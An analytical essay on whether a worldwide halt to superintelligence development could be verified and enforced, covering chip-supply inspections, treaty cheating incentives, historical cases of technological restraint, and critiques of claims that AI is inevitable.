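AI chips are very hard to make, and they are harder to move across borders unnoticed than algorithms or researchers. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore track most new chips from a small number of factories to the data centers that use them. The main exception is China's own supply chain. Taiwan's unusual diplomatic status would complicate inspections, but Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

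Large data centers are also hard to hide. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. It needs big transmission lines and extensive cooling systems, which satellites can see.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) shows how much outsiders can learn from satellite images. Cottier and Bye, who work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, studied images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Its three zones have nearly identical buildings, but the buildings in the northern zones have few cooling towers and so probably don't hold powerful AI chips. In one image, colored ghost images around the fans on other buildings showed that the fans were turning. Cottier and Bye used the number and size of the cooling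 units to work out how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They concluded that the site was running the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

Their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000. An estimate that rough is good enough to find a site, but it couldn't rule out that someone had removed 20,000 chips, so the draft puts inspectors inside. Small clusters are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. Their timetable doesn't have the smallest clusters registered until the second year, despite the 120-day deadline. But most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few large buildings, so inspectors could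 cover most of the chips within days.

Two other specialists, Martin and Kelly (2026), also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier development can be verified and independently audited.

### If a rival carries on

Scher and colleagues agree that one country can't stop AI development alone. In 2025 they guessed that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Even a joint American and Chinese pause might last only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, makes the same point to people who want a slowdown for everyday reasons such as job losses.

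The American lead may have grown since then. Parekh puts it at nine months, up from between three and six, after Washington and American AI companies moved in November to cut off Chinese developers' access to smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centers outside China, and the outputs of American models, which the developers had used to train their own.

China's own hardware is far behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. Electricity isn't holding China back, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast expansion of its power supply that could help narrow the gap.

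Rented chips matter more than Horinger. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, reports an estimate that China has remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s this year and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This year's figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. But a coalition could cut off this access fairly easily because the chips are in other countries. Smuggled chips are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and that wide range suggests nobody has a good count.

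China could break the rules, since Horinger could pass 10²⁴ FLOP within a day. But with only its own chips, it would struggle to get far ahead of existing models in secret. A halt might therefore survive some cheating, as long as somebody noticed before the cheat could finish.

Whether a government would want to cheat depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a government, and being the only one with an aligned superintelligence is worth 2. The attempt ends in catastrophe, worth 0, with probability p. The others catch the cheat in time with probability d, and after sanctions and the loss of its chips it is left with 0.8. On average, cheating is worth:

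2(1 − d)(1 − p) + 0.8d

The less the two governments fear superintelligence, the better inspections have to be to deter cheating. If a government puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, cheating is the better choice unless the chance of being caught is above 80%. If it puts the risk at 50%, any chance of being caught is enough to deter it. Scher and colleagues write that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate governments. It might be enough to get them to sign, but on these numbers they would comply only if inspections had more than an 80% chance of catching them.

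Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, thinks any treaty will be fragile because the apparent gain from breaking it is so large. He proposes that countries publicly agree in advance to punish a defector by more than it gained. But nobody may be able to punish a country that already controls a superintelligence. Manheim answers that the superintelligence would also learn from the public agreement what people wanted done about the defection. This could work only if the superintelligence cared what people wanted, but if it didn't, the defector would have lost too.

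Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough to sign such a treaty in 2025. They describe a gradual route that starts with information sharing, and they say some steps, such as a hotline between the two governments, could be taken right away. Amodei notes that the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this but said the situation needed practical solutions. The AI Futures Project has its own plan. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040. Lifland names the MIRI treaty as another deal the United States could try to negotiate with China.

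### If smaller computers become enough

Limits on chips work only as long as dangerous AI needs many chips. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²² a little over four years from now, and sixteen unmonitored chips could train it in a week.

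This is why the draft bans research as well as training. If a ban slowed the improvement to 30% a year, the same fall would take more than 17 years. A ban might achieve this because frontier research depends on few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep a salary, so a ban on funding and publishing the work would stop many of them. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

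Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that could make the limits obsolete before anyone could lower them.

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement wouldn't survive a fundamentally different and much cheaper way of building AI. A few people with ordinary computers could work on one, and intelligence agencies might never notice. Humans learn from far less data than current models do, which is some reason to think that cheaper methods exist. Nobody knows how long it would take to find one, so the plan can offer a delay of uncertain length. That might be enough if alignment needs ten more years of work, but probably not if it needs several generations.

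The draft treaty lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, these didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. This has since become a problem. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Scher and colleagues had warned that once AI could automate much of its own development, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Inspectors would then have to distinguish homework help from banned research running on the same chips. A treaty signed today would have to be more intrusive than the 2025 draft, or withdraw the strongest models from use.

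### How intrusive enforcement would be

Hodak objected that a training ban would require an exhaustive surveillance state. The draft would impose nothing close to that on most people and businesses. A gamer with a powerful graphics card would notice nothing. Large data centers would have inspectors on site, as some other industries already do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without federal inspectors present.

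Restrictions on research would intrude on personal freedom more than restrictions on data centers. Officials would question researchers about their work and follow their careers, and the penalties for banned research might have to be severe. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They admit that an authoritarian government could abuse such powers, but think the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a good reply to people who expect superintelligence soon, but it won't persuade those who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology, because they see no danger that would justify the new police powers.

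Enforcement would also become more intrusive over time if some of the banned research continued. Once ordinary computers were powerful enough to train dangerous models, governments would have to monitor them or stop enforcing the halt. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring would be possible and say it would certainly not be morally desirable. Hodak's objection is therefore much stronger against a thirty-year halt than against a five-year one.

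The draft's precedents for military force are all attacks on countries without nuclear weapons: the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. A threat to bomb data centers might deter a small country, but carrying it out against China or the United States could start a nuclear war. Those two would have to comply mainly because each feared superintelligence or expected the other to race if it raced.

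### What happens when the halt ends

Suppose a halt lasts ten years and the world's stock of AI chips doubles every two years. When the halt ends, companies can train with 32 times as much computing power as before, and progress that would have taken years could arrive in months. People in the field call this an overhang.

The draft deals with this by banning work on better chips and letting the council cap how many chips factories make each year. The cap would leave room for replacing old chips and expanding modestly. Since AI chips usually last only a few years, a low cap would keep the stock from building up. Governments could also lift the limit gradually, for example by tripling the training threshold each year, and stop if tests went badly.

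An overhang is therefore most dangerous if the halt collapses. The cap is optional, and the council might never agree on one. Even without new chips, a country that broke away could move fast, because 100,000 H100s can pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. Superintelligence would presumably take much more than that, but the country would already have the data centers.

Scher and colleagues considered a stricter version that would eliminate existing chips and chip factories, so that anyone who cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of today's AI. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. These would make a sudden breakout much harder, but it is hard to imagine either government giving its main rival an off switch for a large part of its economy.

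### Whether people have ever given up a useful technology

Germany closed its last nuclear power plants in 2023, though they still worked. So it is literally false that nobody has ever given up a useful technology, a claim some people use to dismiss all plans to stop AI development. Other countries kept their nuclear plants, so the better question is whether the whole world has ever held back from a useful technology. The answer shouldn't depend on defining anything people gave up as not very useful.

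Katja Grace has collected many cases of technologies that people resisted despite strong incentives to pursue them. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she also sets out the objections to slowing AI, including that it would mean convincing a massive number of people, starting with AI professors. Controlling the chip supply chain partly answers this objection, because a few governments could do it without convincing every professor. Four cases from biology test the broader claim.

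"Pause Giant AI Experiments", the 2023 open letter, cited human cloning as a technology that society had paused. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of babies, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned human has been born. But animal cloning continued. Companies sell cloned pets, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Later that year He Jiankui, also a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of gene-edited twins, which broke a related taboo. A court sent him to prison, but only after the twins were born. Restraint on human cloning has held partly because few people want a clone, and those who want children usually have easier ways to have them.

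Biological weapons, Joy's precedent for relinquishment, are a more worrying case. The United States gave them up in 1969, which it found easy because it also had nuclear weapons. A treaty banning biological weapons took effect in 1975 with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. Russia admitted the program only in 1992.

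Research on recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, resembles AI more closely because there was a lot of money to be made from it. In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments, and they largely did. The following year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the suspension with safety rules. As Scher and colleagues note, these still prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The American government began relaxing its own version of the rules within a few years, as experiments went on without the feared accidents and companies saw how profitable the technique could be. Insulin made by engineered bacteria was on the market by 1982.

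This restraint lapsed for a fairly good reason, since biologists learned from small experiments that the danger was smaller than they had feared. Irving doubts that AI researchers will get the chance to learn this way.

The most recent case concerns mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of molecules that are mirror images of those in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognize them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working toward mirror cells, called on everyone not to create them. Nobody has, but this restraint hasn't been seriously tested, because nobody yet knows how to make them and no large company depends on them.

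| Technology | Profit | Military value | How visible a breach is | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small | Almost none | Low until a birth is announced | No confirmed births |
| Biological weapons | Small | Some, but less than nuclear weapons | Low | Most countries complied, but the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Recombinant DNA | Large | Some | Low | Limits relaxed within a few years |
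| Mirror bacteria | Uncertain and distant | Uncertain | Low | Untested |
| Frontier AI | Very large | Very large | High for large sites, low for small ones | No halt yet |

AI development would be harder to stop than any of these because AI offers more profit and military value, although its development is also more visible. Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in military value and visibility. The nuclear nonproliferation treaty has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining, and North Korea left and built its own. The world has survived those failures so far, but if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, it couldn't survive a single failure to prevent it.

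In 1963, governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but not underground, where they were hard to detect. An AI treaty could easily have a similar gap, with firm limits on giant data centers but weak ones on research, which is harder to detect.

People have held back technologies that some of them wanted, so the historical argument against stopping AI fails. But none of those technologies was as profitable and as useful to armies as AI, so these cases give little reason to expect a halt to last without strong inspections and real fear of continued development.

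### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic has announced a much smaller kind of restraint, a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about ten hours for each week of delay. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

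The figure is so small because Anthropic has delayed one stage of work on one model. Its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, with help from the models they already have.

Waiting periods cause longer delays in the same model because they apply again each time a company trains a better AI. A 14-day wait throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

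Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence itself by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They say the effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modeling, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. But the explanation doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A company that holds back one model while its researchers keep working loses little time, which is also why Scher and colleagues would restrict training, chips and research together.

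## What people mean when they call AI inevitable

If even a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by only about four months, it is tempting to conclude that it is coming anyway. People who say this can mean at least four things:

- AI will come whatever anyone does.
- AI will come, given how people are likely to behave.
- Someone else will build it if we don't.
- AI is already here, and nobody can take it back.

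Calling AI inevitable can mean that it will come whatever anyone does. This is fatalism, and only this claim makes action pointless. It can also mean that people are likely to behave in ways that lead to AI, which is a forecast and can turn out wrong if they behave differently.

Politicians and executives often don't make clear which claim they mean. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. William Dally, a senior vice president at Nvidia, suggested there that nobody could limit or prevent AI that already existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contrasted giving people and institutions time to adjust to the technology with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. He didn't mention the option of not building it. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought attempts to pause AI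 were unfeasible, which is a forecast about politics.

The study concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to give up on laws that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it. That seems too strong. Someone can think a technology is unstoppable and still want to regulate it, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a license to develop the most advanced models.

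Dally had a point about models whose weights are already public. But nobody has built superintelligence yet, so there is nothing to take back.

The claim that someone else will build advanced AI if one company stops is often true, but it doesn't follow that someone would build it if every company stopped. Even one company's decision to stop could affect when AI arrives and how carefully its builders work. If the leading company stopped and its closest rival was three months behind, advanced AI would be delayed by up to three months. The new leader might also be more reckless, so the company would have to weigh the delay against that risk.

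### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers knew the slide from a forecast to fatalism as the idle argument. Cicero records it in *On Fate*, with the example of a sick person who wonders whether to call a doctor:

1. Either it is your fate to recover or it is your fate not to.
2. If it is your fate to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. If it is your fate not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
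4. So there is no point in calling one.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected this argument. He replied that fate can tie events together, so you may be fated to recover *by* calling the doctor. If Milo is fated to wrestle at the Olympic Games, it is absurd to say that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. The mistake is to treat "you will recover" as if it meant "you would recover whatever you did".

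People make the same mistake when they go from "someone will build superintelligence" to "someone would build it even if governments tried hard to prevent it". A forecast expressed as a single number can hide the difference. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the United States and China will make a serious joint effort to stop superintelligence. If they do, she puts the chance that someone builds it by 2040 at 30%. If they don't, she puts it at 97%. Her overall forecast is:

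0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.97 ≈ 90%

A second forecaster also says 90%, but he thinks the chance is the same whether or not the two governments act. Both forecasters might call superintelligence almost inevitable. Yet if campaigners raised the chance of a joint effort from 10% to 20%, the first forecaster's estimate would fall to 84%, while the second's would stay at 90%. To judge whether acting is worthwhile, someone who hears "90%" also needs to know what the forecaster expects to happen if people try.

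### The case for inevitability

The boldest recent defense of the idea that AI is inevitable comes from the founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco startup. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reports that the company announced its aim as the "full automation of all work". It already works with leading AI companies, according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*, and its backers include Google's Jeff Dean. So the founders have a commercial interest in the view they defend.

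In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, "regardless of what choices we make now". They write about AI that replaces workers, and they barely discuss alignment. But if they are right about technology in general, their argument applies to superintelligence too.

People who call AI inevitable start with simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminum. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the writer Kevin Kelly collects many more cases, crediting three people with discovering decimal fractions and five with inventing the electric telegraph.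 Kelly (2010) also describes how the psychologist Dean Simonton combined several such lists into 1,546 cases. Kelly takes these cases to show that inventors are almost interchangeable, and that people would still have had telephones without Bell.

Barnett and colleagues think AI fits this pattern. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They also point to societies that developed separately. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, money, tax officials and a standing army, despite more than 10,000 years without contact between the two populations.

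Competition is the most important part of Barnett and colleagues' case. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and failed within five years. Barnett and colleagues accept that countries have held back nuclear power and that people have held back human cloning. They explain that countries had coal, oil and gas to use instead of nuclear power, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They conclude that restraint fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, as they expect AI to do.

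Falling costs strengthen the case that AI is inevitable. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, training a model as capable as one that costs $100 million today will cost about $400,000 in five years, even if chips get no cheaper. Tens of thousands of companies can afford that, compared with a handful that can afford $100 million, so a halt would have to bind more people every year.

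### What simultaneous invention proves

Lists of simultaneous inventions are impressive, but they leave out the inventions that nobody made. Suppose each possible invention attracts one successful inventor on average over some period, and that inventors turn up independently and at random. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting random events, gives these shares:

| Number of successful inventors | Share of possible inventions |
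|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 18% |
| Three or more | 8% |

A historian could fill a book with the duplicate inventions in the last two rows, but the book would leave out the more than a third of possible inventions that never appeared.

Many people are working on AI. If teams succeeded or failed independently, and an average of five would build superintelligence by a certain date, the chance that at least one would succeed is over 99%. It would be natural to call that inevitable. If a well-enforced treaty reduced the average to 0.2, the chance would fall to 18%. These figures are only illustrative, because real teams copy each other's methods and compete for the same chips. The near-certainty comes from the number of capable teams, which depends on money, chips and laws.

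The history of invention gives good reason to expect that one company's withdrawal won't prevent superintelligence, and that a worldwide halt would have to hold back many people who could otherwise build it. But that history is no reason to think they would succeed without chips or funding.

### Where the Mechanize argument goes wrong

Barnett and colleagues move from a forecast to fatalism within a few lines. They say the future is fixed partly by "unavoidable economic incentives", but incentives work only by influencing what people choose. If governments made it a crime to train a frontier model, the incentives would change.

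They also concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, though not give it up altogether. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water. But a fifty-year delay might be long enough to solve alignment, and most advocates of stopping AI want a delay of this kind. The concession therefore allows for most of what these advocates need, unless alignment is impossible in principle.

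Barnett and colleagues say that restraint fails when a technology gives overwhelming advantages to those who adopt it. That reasoning does not apply if superintelligence cannot be aligned, because an unaligned superintelligence would give its builders no such advantage. A government that expected this outcome would have little reason to race. But a government may wrongly believe that its own superintelligence will be aligned. Competition could then still push it to build one, though better evidence might correct the mistake.

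In *Technocalvinism*, Drago disputes the historical claims. The title refers to John Calvin, the Protestant reformer who taught that God decides before people are born whether to save or damn them. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport, and that the Incas carried goods on llamas' backs rather than in carts. Greek craftsmen built a mechanical computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. These cases count heavily against the claim that societies develop the same technologies in the same order.

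Drago's examples are less encouraging for a halt. The Aztecs could do without carts partly because no neighbor was using carts against them, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI on its own would face rivals still developing it. Drago's best modern example is renewable energy, which governments subsidized for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. This shows that people can change which technology gets adopted, but they did so by making a substitute cheap, and narrower AI may not be a full substitute for superintelligence.

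Drago also complains that nothing could refute Mechanize's theory. If people hold back a technology, the theory's defenders can always say that the technology didn't offer a big enough advantage. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance which advantages count as overwhelming. *No True Scotland* makes a similar complaint about determinists who dismiss counterexamples by saying that the societies weren't truly technological. Being impossible to refute is a serious problem for a general law of history, but it matters less for AI, because nearly everyone in this debate agrees that aligned superintelligence would be enormously useful.

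Another of Drago's objections is weaker. He writes that Mechanize wouldn't need to recruit anyone if it believed in inevitability, and he notes that Marx called the workers' revolution a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet urging people to start one. This repeats the idle argument, since Mechanize can consistently expect automation because engineers like its recruits will work on it, just as a patient can expect to recover because a doctor is on the way.

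Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". The invitation makes sense only if engineers can affect when automation arrives, which undermines the idea that people's choices make no difference. If engineers can speed up automation by joining, enough of them could also delay it by refusing.

### Choosing a refrigerator

Much of this talk rests on technological determinism, which usually includes the idea that technology follows its own path, whatever people want. Brown and Duguid found this determinism in both optimists and pessimists. The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in *Prophets of Inevitability* (MIT Technology Review, 1998) that historians and sociologists of technology considered such ideas "laughable". When they study how a technology developed, they find engineers, companies and politicians making choices. For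 example, household refrigerators run on electricity instead of gas because power companies influenced what consumers bought decades ago.

"Laughable" is too dismissive. Robert Merton, one of the best-known sociologists of the twentieth century, thought that scientific discoveries were normally made by several people independently. The refrigerator example also supports less than Winner needs. The power companies influenced what kind of refrigerator people bought, but people would have had refrigerators either way, so choices can shape a technology even when no one can stop it.

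The difference between shaping AI and stopping it matters because alignment concerns what kind of AI people build. If people can shape AI but can't stop it, that supports safety standards and limits on how fast companies go. Anyone who wants a complete halt needs different evidence, such as whether inspectors can find AI chips. Historians can show that developers had alternatives, but not that every developer would have accepted a ban.

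Critics of the industry can sound like determinists too. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders released a video lecture titled "AI could wipe out the working class". Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* cites it as an example of treating AI as an independent force. But companies and their customers would replace the workers, and Sanders, as a senator, can vote on the laws that govern both.

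### How Bostrom and Suleyman reach their forecasts

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini trace much of today's confidence about AI to the Singularity movement, whose members expected technology to accelerate until human affairs changed beyond recognition. Fisher and Severini distinguish people who consider this outcome certain from those who consider it only likely.

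Fisher and Severini place Nick Bostrom in the more cautious group. In *Superintelligence*, he rejected arguments from historical trends and relied on surveys of experts. He concluded that researchers would probably develop human-level AI by the middle of the century, if not considerably sooner. Fisher and Severini object that the experts may have absorbed the same ideas Bostrom wanted to avoid. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran, and only 31% of the people contacted for the more recent survey replied.

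Those are fair criticisms of the sample, though AI's progress since then makes "by mid-century" look late. The wording of the survey matters more to the question of inevitability, because experts had to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, and a worldwide halt would be such a disruption. They therefore estimated how soon AI would arrive if people kept working on it, which can't show whether people could stop.

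Fisher and Severini find that Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to run Microsoft AI, sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself in *The Coming Wave* (2023). Elsewhere he explains it by demand, production costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. Governments could do little about a property of technology, but they regularly change demand, costs and incentives through taxes, liability and export controls. Suleyman ends the book with steps for containing AI, so he isn't a consistent fatalist.

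Another weakness of arguments from growth curves is that early data can hardly distinguish exponential growth from an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he thinks a new technology takes over each time, so overall progress keeps accelerating. The forecaster Theodore Modis replies that overall progress may be an S-curve too. On a standard S-curve, the shortfall from exponential growth equals the share of the ceiling already reached, so a technology at 5% of its ceiling is only 5% below the exponential. Modis has himself misjudged a ceiling, expecting in 2005 that internet use would level off at about 72%. By 2025 it was around 92% in the United States and still rising.

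Neither curve could prove that AI is inevitable. A graph of computing power records what happened while companies were paying for faster chips, and it can't show what would happen if governments made them stop.

Fisher and Severini add that belief in inevitability can intensify the race to build superintelligence. A company that is sure someone will build it has a strong reason to build it first. If enough powerful competitors think this way, their belief helps bring about the outcome they predict.

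### How Altman makes a choice sound like nature

In September 2024, Altman published an essay called *The Intelligence Age*. Barkett (2026) argues in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that the essay presents the decisions of particular companies as the next stage of human history. Altman describes a sequence from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, and writes of a "path" to it, which suggests that the route already existed. He also writes that "we" learned to melt sand, turn it into computer chips and run energy through them to get AI. Here "we" means everybody, although most people had no say in what OpenAI built.

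Barkett's shortest example is Altman's summary of the research behind AI, "deep learning worked". The sentence is active, though Barkett calls it passive, but it leaves out the people who did the work, the investors who paid for it and the rival methods they could have funded. "We bet billions of dollars on deep learning and the bet paid off" would describe the same events and make it clearer that somebody had a choice.

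Altman still gives people a role. He writes that computing power, energy and "human will" lead to the Intelligence Age, and people can withhold their will. In a 2021 essay that Fisher and Severini quote, he was more direct and called the coming change "unstoppable".

Barkett makes the same charge against Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, but the evidence is weaker. Amodei wrote that humanity was already heading toward democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could help it get there sooner. That is a hedged claim about political values, not a claim that people can't stop AI. Barkett is more persuasive in pointing out that neither Altman nor Amodei discusses revenue, investors or competitors in their essays.

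Barkett thinks the two essays are similar because their writers' companies are in the same position. Two essays are too few to establish this, and comparing them with writing by the chief executives of carmakers or solar companies would help show whether the pattern is specific to AI. Barkett also does not study whether readers believed the essays.

### Who benefits from the claim

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, called the myth of inevitability a tranquilizer for the conscience in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He argued that people who believe it no longer feel responsible for what they do. According to Just Tech's piece of the same title, the book also distinguishes deciding, a calculation that a programmer could hand to a machine, from choosing, which takes human judgment. By that distinction, an engineer who thinks AI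 is inevitable may calculate how to build it before anyone else without ever choosing whether to build it.

The belief that someone else will do the work is especially soothing, but it doesn't excuse doing it. A getaway driver is guilty even if the gang had another driver ready. An engineer might still have a good reason to stay, for instance if the replacement would be more careless, but would have to defend the claim that staying does some good.

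James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, is more suspicious of the speakers' motives. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he says that when technology leaders claim nobody can stop progress, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". He notes that for decades people have predicted human-level AI within about twenty years, which is close enough to attract investment but far enough away to postpone accountability. That record used to be a good reason to doubt such predictions, but it is a weaker one now that AI is helping to build its successors.

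Even if O'Sullivan is right about the motives, the claim that AI is inevitable could still be true. But if a company would call its product inevitable whether or not it was, the company's statement shouldn't change a listener's estimate. The same caution applies to critics such as Drago, who co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI to assist individual people. He benefits if engineers believe there is an alternative to full automation.

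A claim is stronger evidence when the person making it wishes it were false. Suppose a worried researcher would call AI unstoppable 60% of the time if it were and 20% of the time if it weren't. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that AI is unstoppable should raise that to 75% after hearing the researcher say so. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts technological determinism and is alarmed by AI because of it, since governments that no longer need their citizens' labor may not treat them well. The researchers at the AI Futures Project would also like much more time. They doubt that superintelligence can be prevented, though they think a long delay is possible, and their doubts are stronger evidence against a permanent stop than the same doubts from Mechanize would be.

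## How talk of inevitability could discourage action

The AI Futures Project may have good reasons to doubt that anyone can prevent superintelligence, but expressing that doubt could still change how its readers behave. Some might give up because acting seems useless. Others might come to like what they expect to happen, join the race because they expect everyone else to, or decide that they aren't to blame for what they build. The passivity objection could hold for any one of these reactions without holding for the others.

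### When acting seems useless

People seldom put much effort into something they think will fail. The psychologist Albert Bandura built a theory of human action around this and used the term collective efficacy for a group's belief that acting together can change an outcome. This belief is more than the sum of the members' confidence in themselves. A gymnastics team does well if each gymnast does, but a soccer team full of excellent players can still lose because they play badly together. A worldwide halt to AI is more like soccer, since one country that carries on can undo everyone else's restraint. An American campaigner might be sure she can persuade her senator and still see no point in trying, because she doubts anybody can persuade the Chinese government.

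A simple rule describes her choice. She acts when:

ΔB + M > C

Here Δ is how much she thinks acting raises the chance of success, B is what success is worth to her, M is what acting is worth to her whether or not it succeeds, and C is what she gives up by acting. If she believes that AI is inevitable whatever anyone does, Δ is zero. She will still act if M is greater than C, for instance because she thinks staying silent would be shameful.

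The belief that acting would work seems to matter a good deal. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, combined 182 results from earlier research on why people join protests and similar efforts. This belief had a medium-sized effect, as did a sense of injustice and identification with the group. By the usual convention, a medium-sized correlation is about 0.3, which would explain roughly a tenth of the differences between people. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) later combined 403 samples with 123,707 participants and added moral conviction as a fourth motive. Convincing a movement's members that they cannot succeed therefore removes one of several reasons to act, and angry people may carry on without it.

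The size of B also matters. Suppose a campaign of a million people would raise the chance of a halt by five percentage points, and a halt would lower the chance that everyone dies by ten points. With 8 billion people alive, the campaign would save 40 million lives on average, or 40 for each campaigner. Now suppose the campaigners hear that AI is inevitable and conclude that they would raise the chance of a halt by only a tenth of a point. They would still expect to save 0.8 lives each, far more than most people could save by spending their evenings on anything else. Someone who reasons this way would consider the campaign pointless only if they were very close to fatalism.

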